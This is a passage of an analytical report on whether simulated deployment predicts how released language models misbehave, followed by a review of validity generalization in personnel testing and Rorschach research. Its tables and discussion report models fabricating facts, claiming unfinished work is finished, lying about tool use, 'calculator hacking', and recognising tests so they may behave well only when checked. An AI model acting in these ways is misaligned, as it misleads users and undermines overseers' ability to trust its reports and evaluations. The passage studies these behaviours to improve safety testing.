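| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
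| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
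| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

### The baselines and the preregistered tests

One baseline is the previous release's rate, shown in the first column of numbers. The other is the forecast fitted to OpenAI's existing tests. In those tests, the prompts that had caused trouble before cover nine of the disallowed-content categories.

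Williams and colleagues preregistered the study by filing their forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests with a public registry before looking at the outcomes. They predicted that the simulation would beat each baseline and that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. They then measured the real rates in about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release.

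The test compares two forecasts by their average difference in log loss across categories. If the forecasts are equally good, each category's difference is equally likely to favor either one. The test therefore reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often the resulting average favors the simulation at least as strongly as the observed average does. When the simulation was compared with the failure prompts, this happened in 24 of 512 combinations, or 4.7%.

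Williams and colleagues changed their forecasts and baselines after the first filing on March 6, 2026. After GPT-5.4's release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. Correcting one strengthened the failure-prompt baseline. The other was a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the previous release's rate look like a worse forecast than it was. The table shows the results at each stage.

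| Version of the analysis | Simulation better than last release's rate | Simulation better than failure prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 categories (p = 0.13) |
| Updated after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The simulation probably forecasts better than the failure prompts, but the evidence is weaker than p = 0.047 suggests. The only forecasts made before the release did not reach statistical significance, and Williams and colleagues say the final result is not confirmatory.

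The simulation did not predict significantly better than the previous release's rate at any stage. Three categories largely determine this result, because log loss gives common behaviors more weight. Together they account for about four-fifths of the total absolute difference in log loss. The simulation did much worse than the baseline on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but much better on lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold increase almost exactly.

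The prediction about new kinds of misalignment held, since the audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found none. But that conclusion assumes the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for this assumption is one retrospective test, which showed that auditing simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have found calculator hacking before that model's release.

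### When rates changed sharply

OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), emphasizes the categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, because they matter most for a release decision. The simulation's estimate was closer to the real rate than the last release's rate was in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9.

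A lab can't use this result to decide when to trust the simulation, because it only learns after release which rates changed. The comparison also favors the simulation, because the 11 categories are the ones where last release's rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more. Even a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 1.5 in every category would beat last release's rate in all 11, though it would do worse in the other 9.

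Before release, a lab can see where the simulation forecasts a large change, but not where one will occur. In the published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in eight categories. It got the direction right in five of the eight, and its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the last release's rate was in four of the eight. By this measure, its forecasts of large changes were no more reliable than assuming no change.

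Even so, using the last release's rate as the forecast can never predict an increase, so a lab may value a method that sometimes can. The best evidence that the simulation can predict increases comes from nine disallowed-content categories over three releases. When the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the failure prompts. Three of the failure prompts' six errors were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases, about the same as guessing.

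### Why the correlation of 0.91 is weak evidence

Across three releases and 20 categories, the simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would score well on this measure because the rates differ so much between categories. For example, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 150 times as often as it reasoned that it was being tested. A forecaster who knew only that the first behavior is common and the second is rare would already achieve much of that correlation. For GPT-5.4, the previous release's rates alone had a correlation of 0.87 with the real rates, compared with 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts.

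A more informative test is whether the simulation predicted the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The correlation between forecast and actual changes, again on a logarithmic scale, is only 0.39, which could be due to chance with 20 categories. Leaving out calculator hacking, which the simulation forecast badly, raises the correlation to 0.73, so the simulation may still provide a useful signal for the other categories. Both correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the forecast and actual changes are measured from the same GPT-5.2 rates and share any error in them.

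### Combining the simulation with last release's rate

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts with forecasts based on the last release's misbehavior rate. They did not test whether combining the two beats using the last release's rate alone, which matters because a lab has both. The published rates allow a rough version of this test, in which the combined forecast for each category is the average of the two.

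| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Correlation with real rates | Average error | Total log loss, compared with last release's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last release's rate | 0.87 | 1.80-fold | – |
| Simulation | 0.88 | 1.75-fold | 0.00065 worse |
| Average of the two | 0.90 | 1.70-fold | 0.00047 better |

The average does best on all three measures, including log loss, where the simulation alone does not beat last release's rate. But the improvement is far from statistically significant, and without the category of lying about tools, the average would have a worse log loss than last release's rate. The simulation may therefore have incremental validity, but one release is too little data to show it.

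A lab might get a better forecast by simulating both the old and new models, then multiplying last release's real rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one. If the simulation underestimates harassment by the old model, it will probably underestimate harassment by the new one too, and the ratio can cancel this shared bias. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, so last release's rate of 17.9 becomes a forecast of 31.4. That is closer to the real rate of 39.0 than either the simulated rate or last release's rate. Over the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures for both simulations, this method has an average error of 1.38-fold, compared with 1.48-fold for the simulation and 1.63-fold for last release's rate. Nine categories are too few to establish which method is best, and they don't include calculator hacking.

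OpenAI has since begun reporting changes by comparing simulations of the old and new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol and that disallowed mental health responses would fall by about 40%. Checking such forecasts after each release would provide the data needed for the combined test.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

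In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using the previous release's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three. A lab that relied on the simulation would have expected the rate to fall by about 85% from the previous release, but it roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

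The researchers traced the errors by rerunning the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. In this run, any gap between simulated and real rates had to come mainly from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. Comparing this run with the original forecast showed how much the change in users' conversations mattered. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its contribution, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

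The researchers suspected that the main cause of the error was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that served real users, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because a lab can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. According to OpenAI, a later simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic had a median error of only 1.2-fold for disallowed content. That figure measures how well the simulation reproduces a past deployment, so errors in forecasting a new one could be larger.

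Improving the method has also made it harder to validate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts that it called experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By the time real rates were available, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with the forecasts. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only release for which OpenAI had reported checking forecasts made without knowledge of the outcomes. A lab could avoid this problem by keeping the old versions of its software and graders until it has scored the forecasts made with them.

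Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. For these agents, Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this method on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A judge model compared each simulated run with the real one and picked which was real. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra help. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

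A simulation can fool a judge without forecasting accurately, especially since the researchers had tuned this one against that judge. Better evidence is their report that simulated and real misalignment rates were similar when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks. But the original run is less useful when a new model takes a different path. OpenAI later compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior.

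### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors can't replay a developer's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also replayed public conversations from WildChat. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of misbehavior 63.9% of the time, significantly better than guessing.

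Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat forecasts and real rates was 0.65, but like the 0.91, it mixes common and rare behaviors. To remove those differences, they also ranked the five models within each category. The WildChat and real rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. This is better evidence that the forecasts capture differences between models, although it doesn't show that they beat a simple guess such as ranking the models by age.

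Hiding the model's reasoning from the graders made the WildChat forecasts only modestly worse, as in Sheahan and Carroll's comparison above. Williams and colleagues found that the average error for the misalignment categories was 2.5-fold when graders saw the reasoning and 3.1-fold when they didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

WildChat's main weakness is that it contains few conversations in which the model acts as an agent. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories closely tied to such work, including fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking, and report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since it is otherwise hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories. The real rates in this comparison came from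 ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in Codex, so WildChat may predict the behavior of coding agents even less well.

A forecast based on WildChat could help an outside auditor more than a more accurate forecast would help the developer. The developer already knows the last release's actual misbehavior rates, which are hard to improve on as a forecast. An auditor often doesn't have those rates, so a WildChat forecast may be the best one available even if it is wrong by a factor of two or three.

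### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It could make any safety test a poor predictor, because a model might behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. But the error may not always make a model look safer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes 2025 research in which artificially changing models' test awareness shifted their safety-relevant behavior in different directions for different models.

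Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed each finished transcript to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and, as a third measure, for "metagaming", or reasoning about oversight. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded.

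| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning shows metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
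| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

On all three measures, simulated deployment resembles real traffic far more closely than the alignment tests do, as one would expect when each simulated transcript is a real conversation with a new last reply. The detection rates near 100% are less alarming than they look, because the detector mostly relied on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions, and recognizing a mathematics exam need not change how a model answers it. Asking afterward also can't show whether the model recognized the test while answering. The differences in reasoning are more worrying, because monitors judged more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments that thoughts about being tested had affected the model's decisions.

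The simulation probably forecast better than the failure prompts because it used a representative sample of conversations, while the failure prompts were deliberately difficult. Lower evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain the difference, since the failure prompts also came from real conversations and should have contained few signs of a test. To measure how much evaluation awareness harms forecasts, a lab would need to compare two tests that cover the same situations but differ in how artificial they look.

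Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar check to an open-weight model, Beam. A judge model searched Beam's reasoning and final responses for statements that Beam was being tested. Such statements were about as common in most of Reflection's safety tests as in Beam's responses to WildChat prompts, which stood in for real use. The rate was higher in jailbreak tests, partly because Beam sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Pointing this out may be desirable in a real attack, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean the jailbreak tests are unrealistic.

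Reflection warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so its check can identify obviously artificial tests but can't show that the others are realistic. The check also doesn't compare Beam's test scores with Beam's behavior in deployment, which is the only way to find out whether the scores predict that behavior.

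## Whether a result from one setting holds in another

A lab can't check a signal against a model's behavior in deployment until it has released the model. Until then, it has to rely on evidence from older models and judge whether that evidence still applies. Employers had the same problem with hiring tests, and psychologists have argued about it since the 1970s.

### The case for generalizing

Personnel psychologists once believed that a test's validity depended on the workplace, because the same kind of test predicted performance well at one company and badly at another, even when the jobs looked alike. They called this view situational specificity and advised employers to validate a test again for each job.

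Frank Schmidt and John Hunter replied in 1977 that most of this variation didn't come from differences between workplaces. They attributed it to artifacts, which are flaws in studies that make results differ even when the test's validity doesn't. Many studies were small, and some used less reliable measures of job performance than others. Studies also differed in range restriction, a narrowing of the sample's spread of scores that usually lowers the observed correlation. For example, if a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores may be too similar to show how well the test works.

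Small samples alone can make studies of the same test disagree widely. The US Employment Service ran 515 studies of one ability test, with an average of 75 people per study and an average correlation of 0.25 with job performance. Even if the true correlation had been 0.25 in every workplace, 95% of the studies would have found correlations between 0.04 and 0.46, and about four in ten would not have reached statistical significance. An employer with a nonsignificant result might have dropped a test that worked. Schmidt and colleagues (1993) wrote that believers in situational specificity, the idea that a test's validity depends on the workplace, had overlooked this and wrongly trusted significance tests to control for sampling error.

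Schmidt and Hunter's method estimates how much validity really varies:

1. Average the correlations from all the studies, giving larger studies more weight.
2. Calculate the variance of the correlations around that average.
3. Subtract the variance expected from sampling error, which is (1 − r²)² / (n − 1), where r is the average correlation and n is the average sample size.
4. Subtract the variance expected from differences in reliability and range restriction.
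5. Correct the average itself for unreliable outcomes and range restriction.

The 75% rule treats validity as constant across settings if artifacts account for at least 75% of the variance. The reasoning is that the rest probably comes from artifacts nobody can correct for, such as errors in recording data.

If more variance remains, researchers report a credibility interval, the range that contains most of the true validities. An 80% credibility interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the average, so nine in ten settings should have a validity above its lower end. A confidence interval instead measures how precisely the average is known, and it shrinks as studies accumulate.

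DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) describe validity generalization as a way to find out whether a test predicts job performance regardless of the setting. A test can meet this standard and still predict much better in some settings than in others. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *2007-2008 James McKeen Cattell Fellow Award* citation for Schmidt, work on validity generalization led psychologists to abandon situational specificity, the view that a test's validity depends on the setting.

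### Objections to the method

In Schmitt's (1984) meta-analysis, however, much of the variance between studies remained after correcting for sample size, although differences in reliability and range restriction could explain some of it.

James, Demaree and Mulaik objected in 1986 to the 75% rule and to using raw correlations in the calculation. They preferred Fisher's z, a transformation whose sampling error depends on sample size but hardly at all on the true correlation. Schmidt, Hunter and Raju defended the original method in 1988. For correlations around 0.25, the choice between raw correlations and Fisher's z makes little difference.

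The 75% rule is a bigger problem because small studies can satisfy it even when validity varies a lot. Suppose true validities average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.06, so most are between 0.13 and 0.37. With 75 people per study, sampling error would make up 77% of the observed variance, and someone applying the rule would conclude that validity is constant. With 300 people per study, sampling error would make up only 45%, and they would conclude that validity varies across the same workplaces.

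The method also assumes that artifacts, such as unreliable ratings, are unrelated to each other and to true validity. A company with rigid procedures, for example, may leave its workers little room to perform differently, which could make performance ratings less reliable and ability matter less. Subtracting the effect of unreliable ratings could then remove a real difference between workplaces.

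### Correcting for range restriction

The standard correction for range restriction is:

corrected correlation = r·U / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the observed correlation, and U is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people studied. With r = 0.25 and U = 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.36.

The formula applies when the employer selected people on the test itself. In a concurrent study, researchers usually give the test to employees who were hired some other way, such as by interview. The employees' test scores are then less spread out than applicants' scores only to the extent that the test correlates with whatever the employer used. If applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the employees' standard deviation is:

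√(1 − c²(1 − s²))

Here c is the correlation between the test and the hiring method, and s is the standard deviation of the employees' scores on the hiring method. The values in the table come from *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

| Share of applicants hired | Employees' SD if hired on the test | If hired on a method correlating 0.50 with the test | If hired on a method correlating 0.90 with the test |
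|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Sackett and colleagues found no correlations above about 0.50 between different types of hiring measure, so concurrent studies should usually need little correction.

### Corrections applied to the wrong studies

Meta-analysts had nevertheless been making large corrections. Calculating U requires applicants' scores, which usually exist only for predictive studies, where people take the test before they are hired. Meta-analysts applied the average U from those studies to all the others, although about 80% of validity studies are concurrent. Suppose every study finds a correlation of 0.25, and U is 1.5 in the 20% that are predictive and close to 1 in the rest. Correcting only the predictive studies gives an average correlation of 0.27, while correcting every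 study with a U of 1.5 gives 0.36.

Some meta-analysts also estimated U from hiring rates by assuming that employers selected people on the test alone. Sackett and colleagues checked this assumption with SAT scores at 174 colleges, which offered places to 62% of applicants on average. Selection on SAT scores alone would give a U of 1.54 at that rate, but the actual average was 1.2.

The best-known estimate in the field, a validity of 0.51 for cognitive ability tests, had a different problem. Hunter had no applicant scores for the Employment Service studies, so he used the spread of scores among workers in all jobs combined, which gave a U of 1.5. But the employers had not used the test scores for hiring, so a U that large would have required them to hire on something that correlated at least 0.80 with the test. In a later set of 264 similar studies, U was 1.06.

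Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate for cognitive ability from 0.51 to 0.31. Most of the drop comes from removing Hunter's range correction, since his own figure without it was 0.36. The rest comes from including jobs of every complexity and adding other studies. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, had the highest estimate, at 0.42.

Variation between settings makes the ranking less clear. The lower end of the 80% credibility interval for validity is 0.18 for structured interviews, 0.13 for ability tests, and 0.26 for biographical questionnaires scored with weights fitted to past data, although the questionnaires' average validity is only 0.38. An employer who wants to avoid a poor result might therefore prefer the questionnaire.

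*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputed the case against correcting concurrent studies for range restriction and described settings where the restriction would be substantial. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023) replied that such settings are uncommon. It also supported making the correction when the necessary information is available.

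Another critique, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023), points out that most of the new estimates are the old ones without the correction. *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (Ones and Viswesvaran) argues that several kinds of range restriction affect both types of study. For example, if poor performers leave before a study begins, the range of job performance narrows too.

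As critics say, failing to correct for range restriction usually underestimates validity, but probably not by much. When Sackett and colleagues applied the largest average restriction they considered plausible, their estimate for ability tests rose only from 0.31 to 0.34. Reaching the earlier estimate of 0.51 would require about as much restriction as when employers hire the top 10% on a measure that correlates 0.90 with the test. That may happen at some companies, but it is unlikely to be typical.

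### Recalculating the gains over ability tests

In *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology* (1998), Schmidt and Hunter used ability tests as the baseline and calculated how much each of 18 other procedures added. If the baseline's validity was wrong, so were all of those gains. The table shows seven of the gains recalculated with the two-predictor formula given earlier, using the 2022 validities and the 1998 correlations with ability.

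| Procedure | Correlation with ability | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Gain over ability, 1998 | Gain over ability, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Integrity test | 0 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Biographical data | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Work sample | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
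| Assessment center | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Some gains rose and others fell. In 1998, biographical data seemed to add almost nothing because they overlap with ability, which seemed to predict so well. Most of their new gain comes from the drop in the validity of ability, which alone would have raised the gain from 0.01 to 0.07. Work samples add less than before because their own validity fell sharply, mainly as a result of newer data.

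For an employer who already uses structured interviews, adding an ability test raises validity by 0.12 using the 1998 figures and by 0.04 using the 2022 figures. With a later estimate of 0.23 for the validity of ability tests, the gain is only about 0.01. These gains are approximate because Sackett and colleagues have since adjusted some of the correlations between procedures.

Validity estimates changed less for combinations of procedures than for individual ones. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every possible combination of five common procedures, including each one alone, and got 0.47 with the new figures and 0.51 with the old ones. A lab that finds an error in its baseline's validity should likewise recalculate what each signal adds, even if the full system's accuracy hardly changes.

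### Models that are never released

AI labs create range restriction when they use a safety test to decide which models to release. A model that fails the test never reaches users, so nobody can find out how it would have behaved with them. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on one evaluation of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorized and another of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

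Withholding the model may well have been the right decision, but it also removed a case that could have shown whether low scores on those evaluations predict misbehavior in real use. Testing can also remove cases before internal use. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it, so a model that failed would have no record of internal use either.

This kind of restriction matters most because the lab selects on the test itself. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with safe behavior among all the models a lab trains, and the lab releases the better-scoring half. Among the released models, the correlation falls to about 0.33. The correlation for a new signal that played no part in the decision will fall much less. The next table uses assumed correlations of 0.40 between the new signal and safe behavior and 0.10 between the new signal and the existing test.

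| | All models | Released half |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test's correlation with safe behavior | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| New signal's correlation with safe behavior | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gain in R² from adding the new signal | 0.124 | 0.147 |

Among released models, the new signal looks better than the existing test, although it is worse across all models. A lab that replaced the test on this evidence would give up the better predictor. But the estimate of incremental validity, the gain in R² from adding the signal to the test, is only slightly too large, so the lab would still be right to add the signal.

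The lab can correct for this restriction if it keeps the scores of every model it tested, including those it withheld. Outside researchers usually see only released models, so they can't calculate U. The correction also assumes that the relationship between scores and behavior is the same among the models that failed, which nobody can check without outcomes for them. With only 20 released models, an observed correlation of 0.33 could plausibly reflect a true one anywhere from −0.13 to 0.67, a much wider range than the difference the correction makes.

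No formula will help if the lab keeps retraining a model until it passes, because training may raise the score without improving the behavior, which changes the relationship between the two that the lab is trying to estimate. Simulated deployment could provide a substitute outcome for models that are withheld, but only to the extent that the simulation has predicted real behavior.

### Whether combined detectors keep their advantage

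Combining signals adds another way to fail in a new setting, because the weights may no longer suit the data. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tested this for detectors of hallucinations (false answers). For short answers, they combined up to 17 measures of uncertainty in four ways, including logistic regression. Some measures used the probabilities the model gave to its words, while others were based on whether ten further answers to the same question agreed with the first.

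On new questions from the dataset used for training, the best combination beat the best single measure in 30 of 32 tests. The researchers then tested each combination on another dataset of the same general type, such as a different collection of math problems. The combination still beat the best single measure in 23 of 28 tests, tied in 2 and lost in 3. Its AUC was at most 0.03 lower than that of a combination trained on the second dataset.

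Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single measure using the test data, which made it harder to beat, but they also reported whichever of the four combination methods did best in each test, which favored the combinations. The 28 tests are not independent, since they come from seven transfers between datasets, each repeated with the same four models. The results are good evidence that combinations can still help when the questions change modestly. The researchers did not test transfer between different types of task or from one model to another.

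Their results for single measures suggest that moving between models could be harder. This table shows the best AUC on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, for two kinds of measure.

| Model | Using word probabilities from one answer | Using text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.611 | 0.816 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.542 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4o | 0.842 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.778 |

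Word probabilities worked about as well as text for the GPT models but were close to useless for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Schmidt and Hunter showed that psychologists had mistaken sampling error for real differences between workplaces, but with 1,000 questions per model, sampling error can't explain a gap this large. An average AUC of 0.69 for word probabilities wouldn't describe any of the four models well. The text measures varied much less across models, so pooling their results would be more reasonable.

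A combination trained on GPT-4o might give word probabilities a lot of weight and then do badly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Holding out whole models for testing, as recommended earlier, would reveal this. A lab should also check the alarm threshold on each new model, because a combination's false positive rate can change even when its AUC doesn't.

### When to pool and when to check locally

Pooling evidence across models makes sense when the signal, outcome and baseline are measured the same way, and the gain has varied little across models from several developers. Suppose adding a judge to a lab's existing monitor has raised the AUC by 0.03 on average, and the true gain varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 80% credibility interval for the true gain on a similar new model then runs from about 0.017 to 0.043. If a gain of 0.017 would justify the judge's cost, the lab can reasonably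 install it on that model without waiting for a full local study.

That conclusion depends on having enough models to estimate the variation. With four independent models, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from about half to nearly four times the observed one. With 20, the range narrows to about 0.8 to 1.5 times.

A local check matters more when the new model comes from a different developer or was trained differently. In AuditBench, tools that helped with models trained one way often failed with models trained another way. A change in the baseline is also a reason to check, even if the signal still works, because a probe that added a lot to an old text monitor may add nothing to a stronger replacement.

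Probes need fresh checks on a new model more often than judges do, because a lab can use the same judge with the same instructions on every model but usually has to train a new probe for each one. Evidence from earlier models shows that the method for building probes tends to work, but the new probe may still fail, so the lab should test it on at least some labeled cases from the new model.

A small local study shouldn't simply override the pooled evidence, though, because that would repeat the mistake employers made before 1977. Schmidt and Hunter's original proposal was Bayesian, and used results from other workplaces as a starting point for the next one. A lab can do the same by taking a weighted average of the pooled and local estimates, with this weight on the local one:

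weight on local result = variance between models / (variance between models + squared standard error of local result)

Suppose the pooled gain in AUC is 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.02 between models, and a local study finds a loss of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.03. The local result gets a weight of 0.31, so the combined estimate is a gain of about 0.018. If a larger local study found the same loss with a standard error of 0.01, its weight would be 0.80 and the estimate would fall to about −0.002. The lab would then have little reason to expect the signal to help with this model, even though it helped with others on average.

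## Why measures stay in use without evidence that they add anything

When Howard Garb reviewed clinical research on incremental validity in 1984, only 32 studies met his criteria. According to Hunsley and Meyer, researchers had never tested many common measures for incremental validity and had done little to follow up promising results.

Garb found that biographical data, the MMPI and neuropsychological tests improved predictions about adults in some settings. Adding videotapes of an interview to the transcripts did not improve predictions. The Rorschach, in which people describe what they see in inkblots, gave inconsistent results.

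Researchers have since published scores of studies testing whether a measure adds predictive value, and these have influenced hiring the most. Hunsley and Meyer aren't surprised, because employers have clearly defined outcomes to predict and lose money when they predict badly. Without those conditions, a measure can stay in use for decades whether or not it adds anything. The Rorschach, handwriting analysis and emotional intelligence tests have all stayed in use, but the evidence supports a different conclusion about each.

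### The Rorschach

In 1999, Garb called for a moratorium on using the Rorschach in clinics and courts. Wood, Garb and colleagues (2002) set out the main criticisms of the Comprehensive System, the most popular way to score the test, in *Clinical Assessment*. Only a few of its scores had shown incremental validity over questionnaires, and the gains were often small. Psychologists' judgments became more accurate with the MMPI but not with the Rorschach. The Rorschach also took about two and a half hours of a psychologist's time, compared with half an hour for the MMPI-2.

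Rorschach scores barely correlate with questionnaires that were once thought to measure the same traits. Defenders argued that the inkblots reveal aspects of personality that questionnaires miss. Wood and colleagues replied that, if so, adding the Rorschach to questionnaires should improve predictions a lot, and it rarely had.

A much larger review, *The validity of individual Rorschach variables* (Mihura et al., 2013), covered 65 scores. The average correlation was 0.27 with outside evidence such as diagnoses and observers' ratings, and 0.08 with people's reports about themselves. Thirty scores had good or excellent support, 10 had modest support, 13 had little or none, and 12 had no relevant studies. The best-supported scores mostly concerned perception and thinking.

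The critics Wood, Garb and colleagues (2015) accepted part of this in *A Second Look at the Validity of Widely Used Rorschach Indices*. They withdrew the call for a moratorium, but only for the scores related to cognitive ability and disordered thinking. They then reanalyzed the four other scores with the highest validity, adding unpublished dissertations.

| Score | What it is meant to measure | Validity, 2013 | Validity, 2015 reanalysis |
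|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide Constellation | Suicide risk | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Weighted Sum of Color | Influence of emotions on thought | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Sum of Shading | Distressing inner experiences | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Anatomy and X-ray | Preoccupation with the body | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The dissertations explain only part of the drop for Sum of Shading. Wood and colleagues' estimate from the published studies fell from 0.41 to 0.22 when they changed some of the comparison groups, before they added anything new. In *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses* (2015), Mihura, Meyer and colleagues replied that the reanalysis contained many errors, left out relevant studies and relied on dissertations of doubtful quality. They also said their own checks had found no publication bias.

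The validity of the two disputed scores is therefore uncertain, but even the higher figures wouldn't establish incremental validity. For cognitive impairment, Wood and colleagues recommend an ordinary intelligence test, because there is little evidence that the Rorschach works as well. The strongest case for the Rorschach is for the narrower use of scores that detect distorted perceptions and odd thinking, as in schizophrenia. The critics now endorse clinical use of those scores, although their 2002 review found that they too often lacked convincing evidence of incremental validity.

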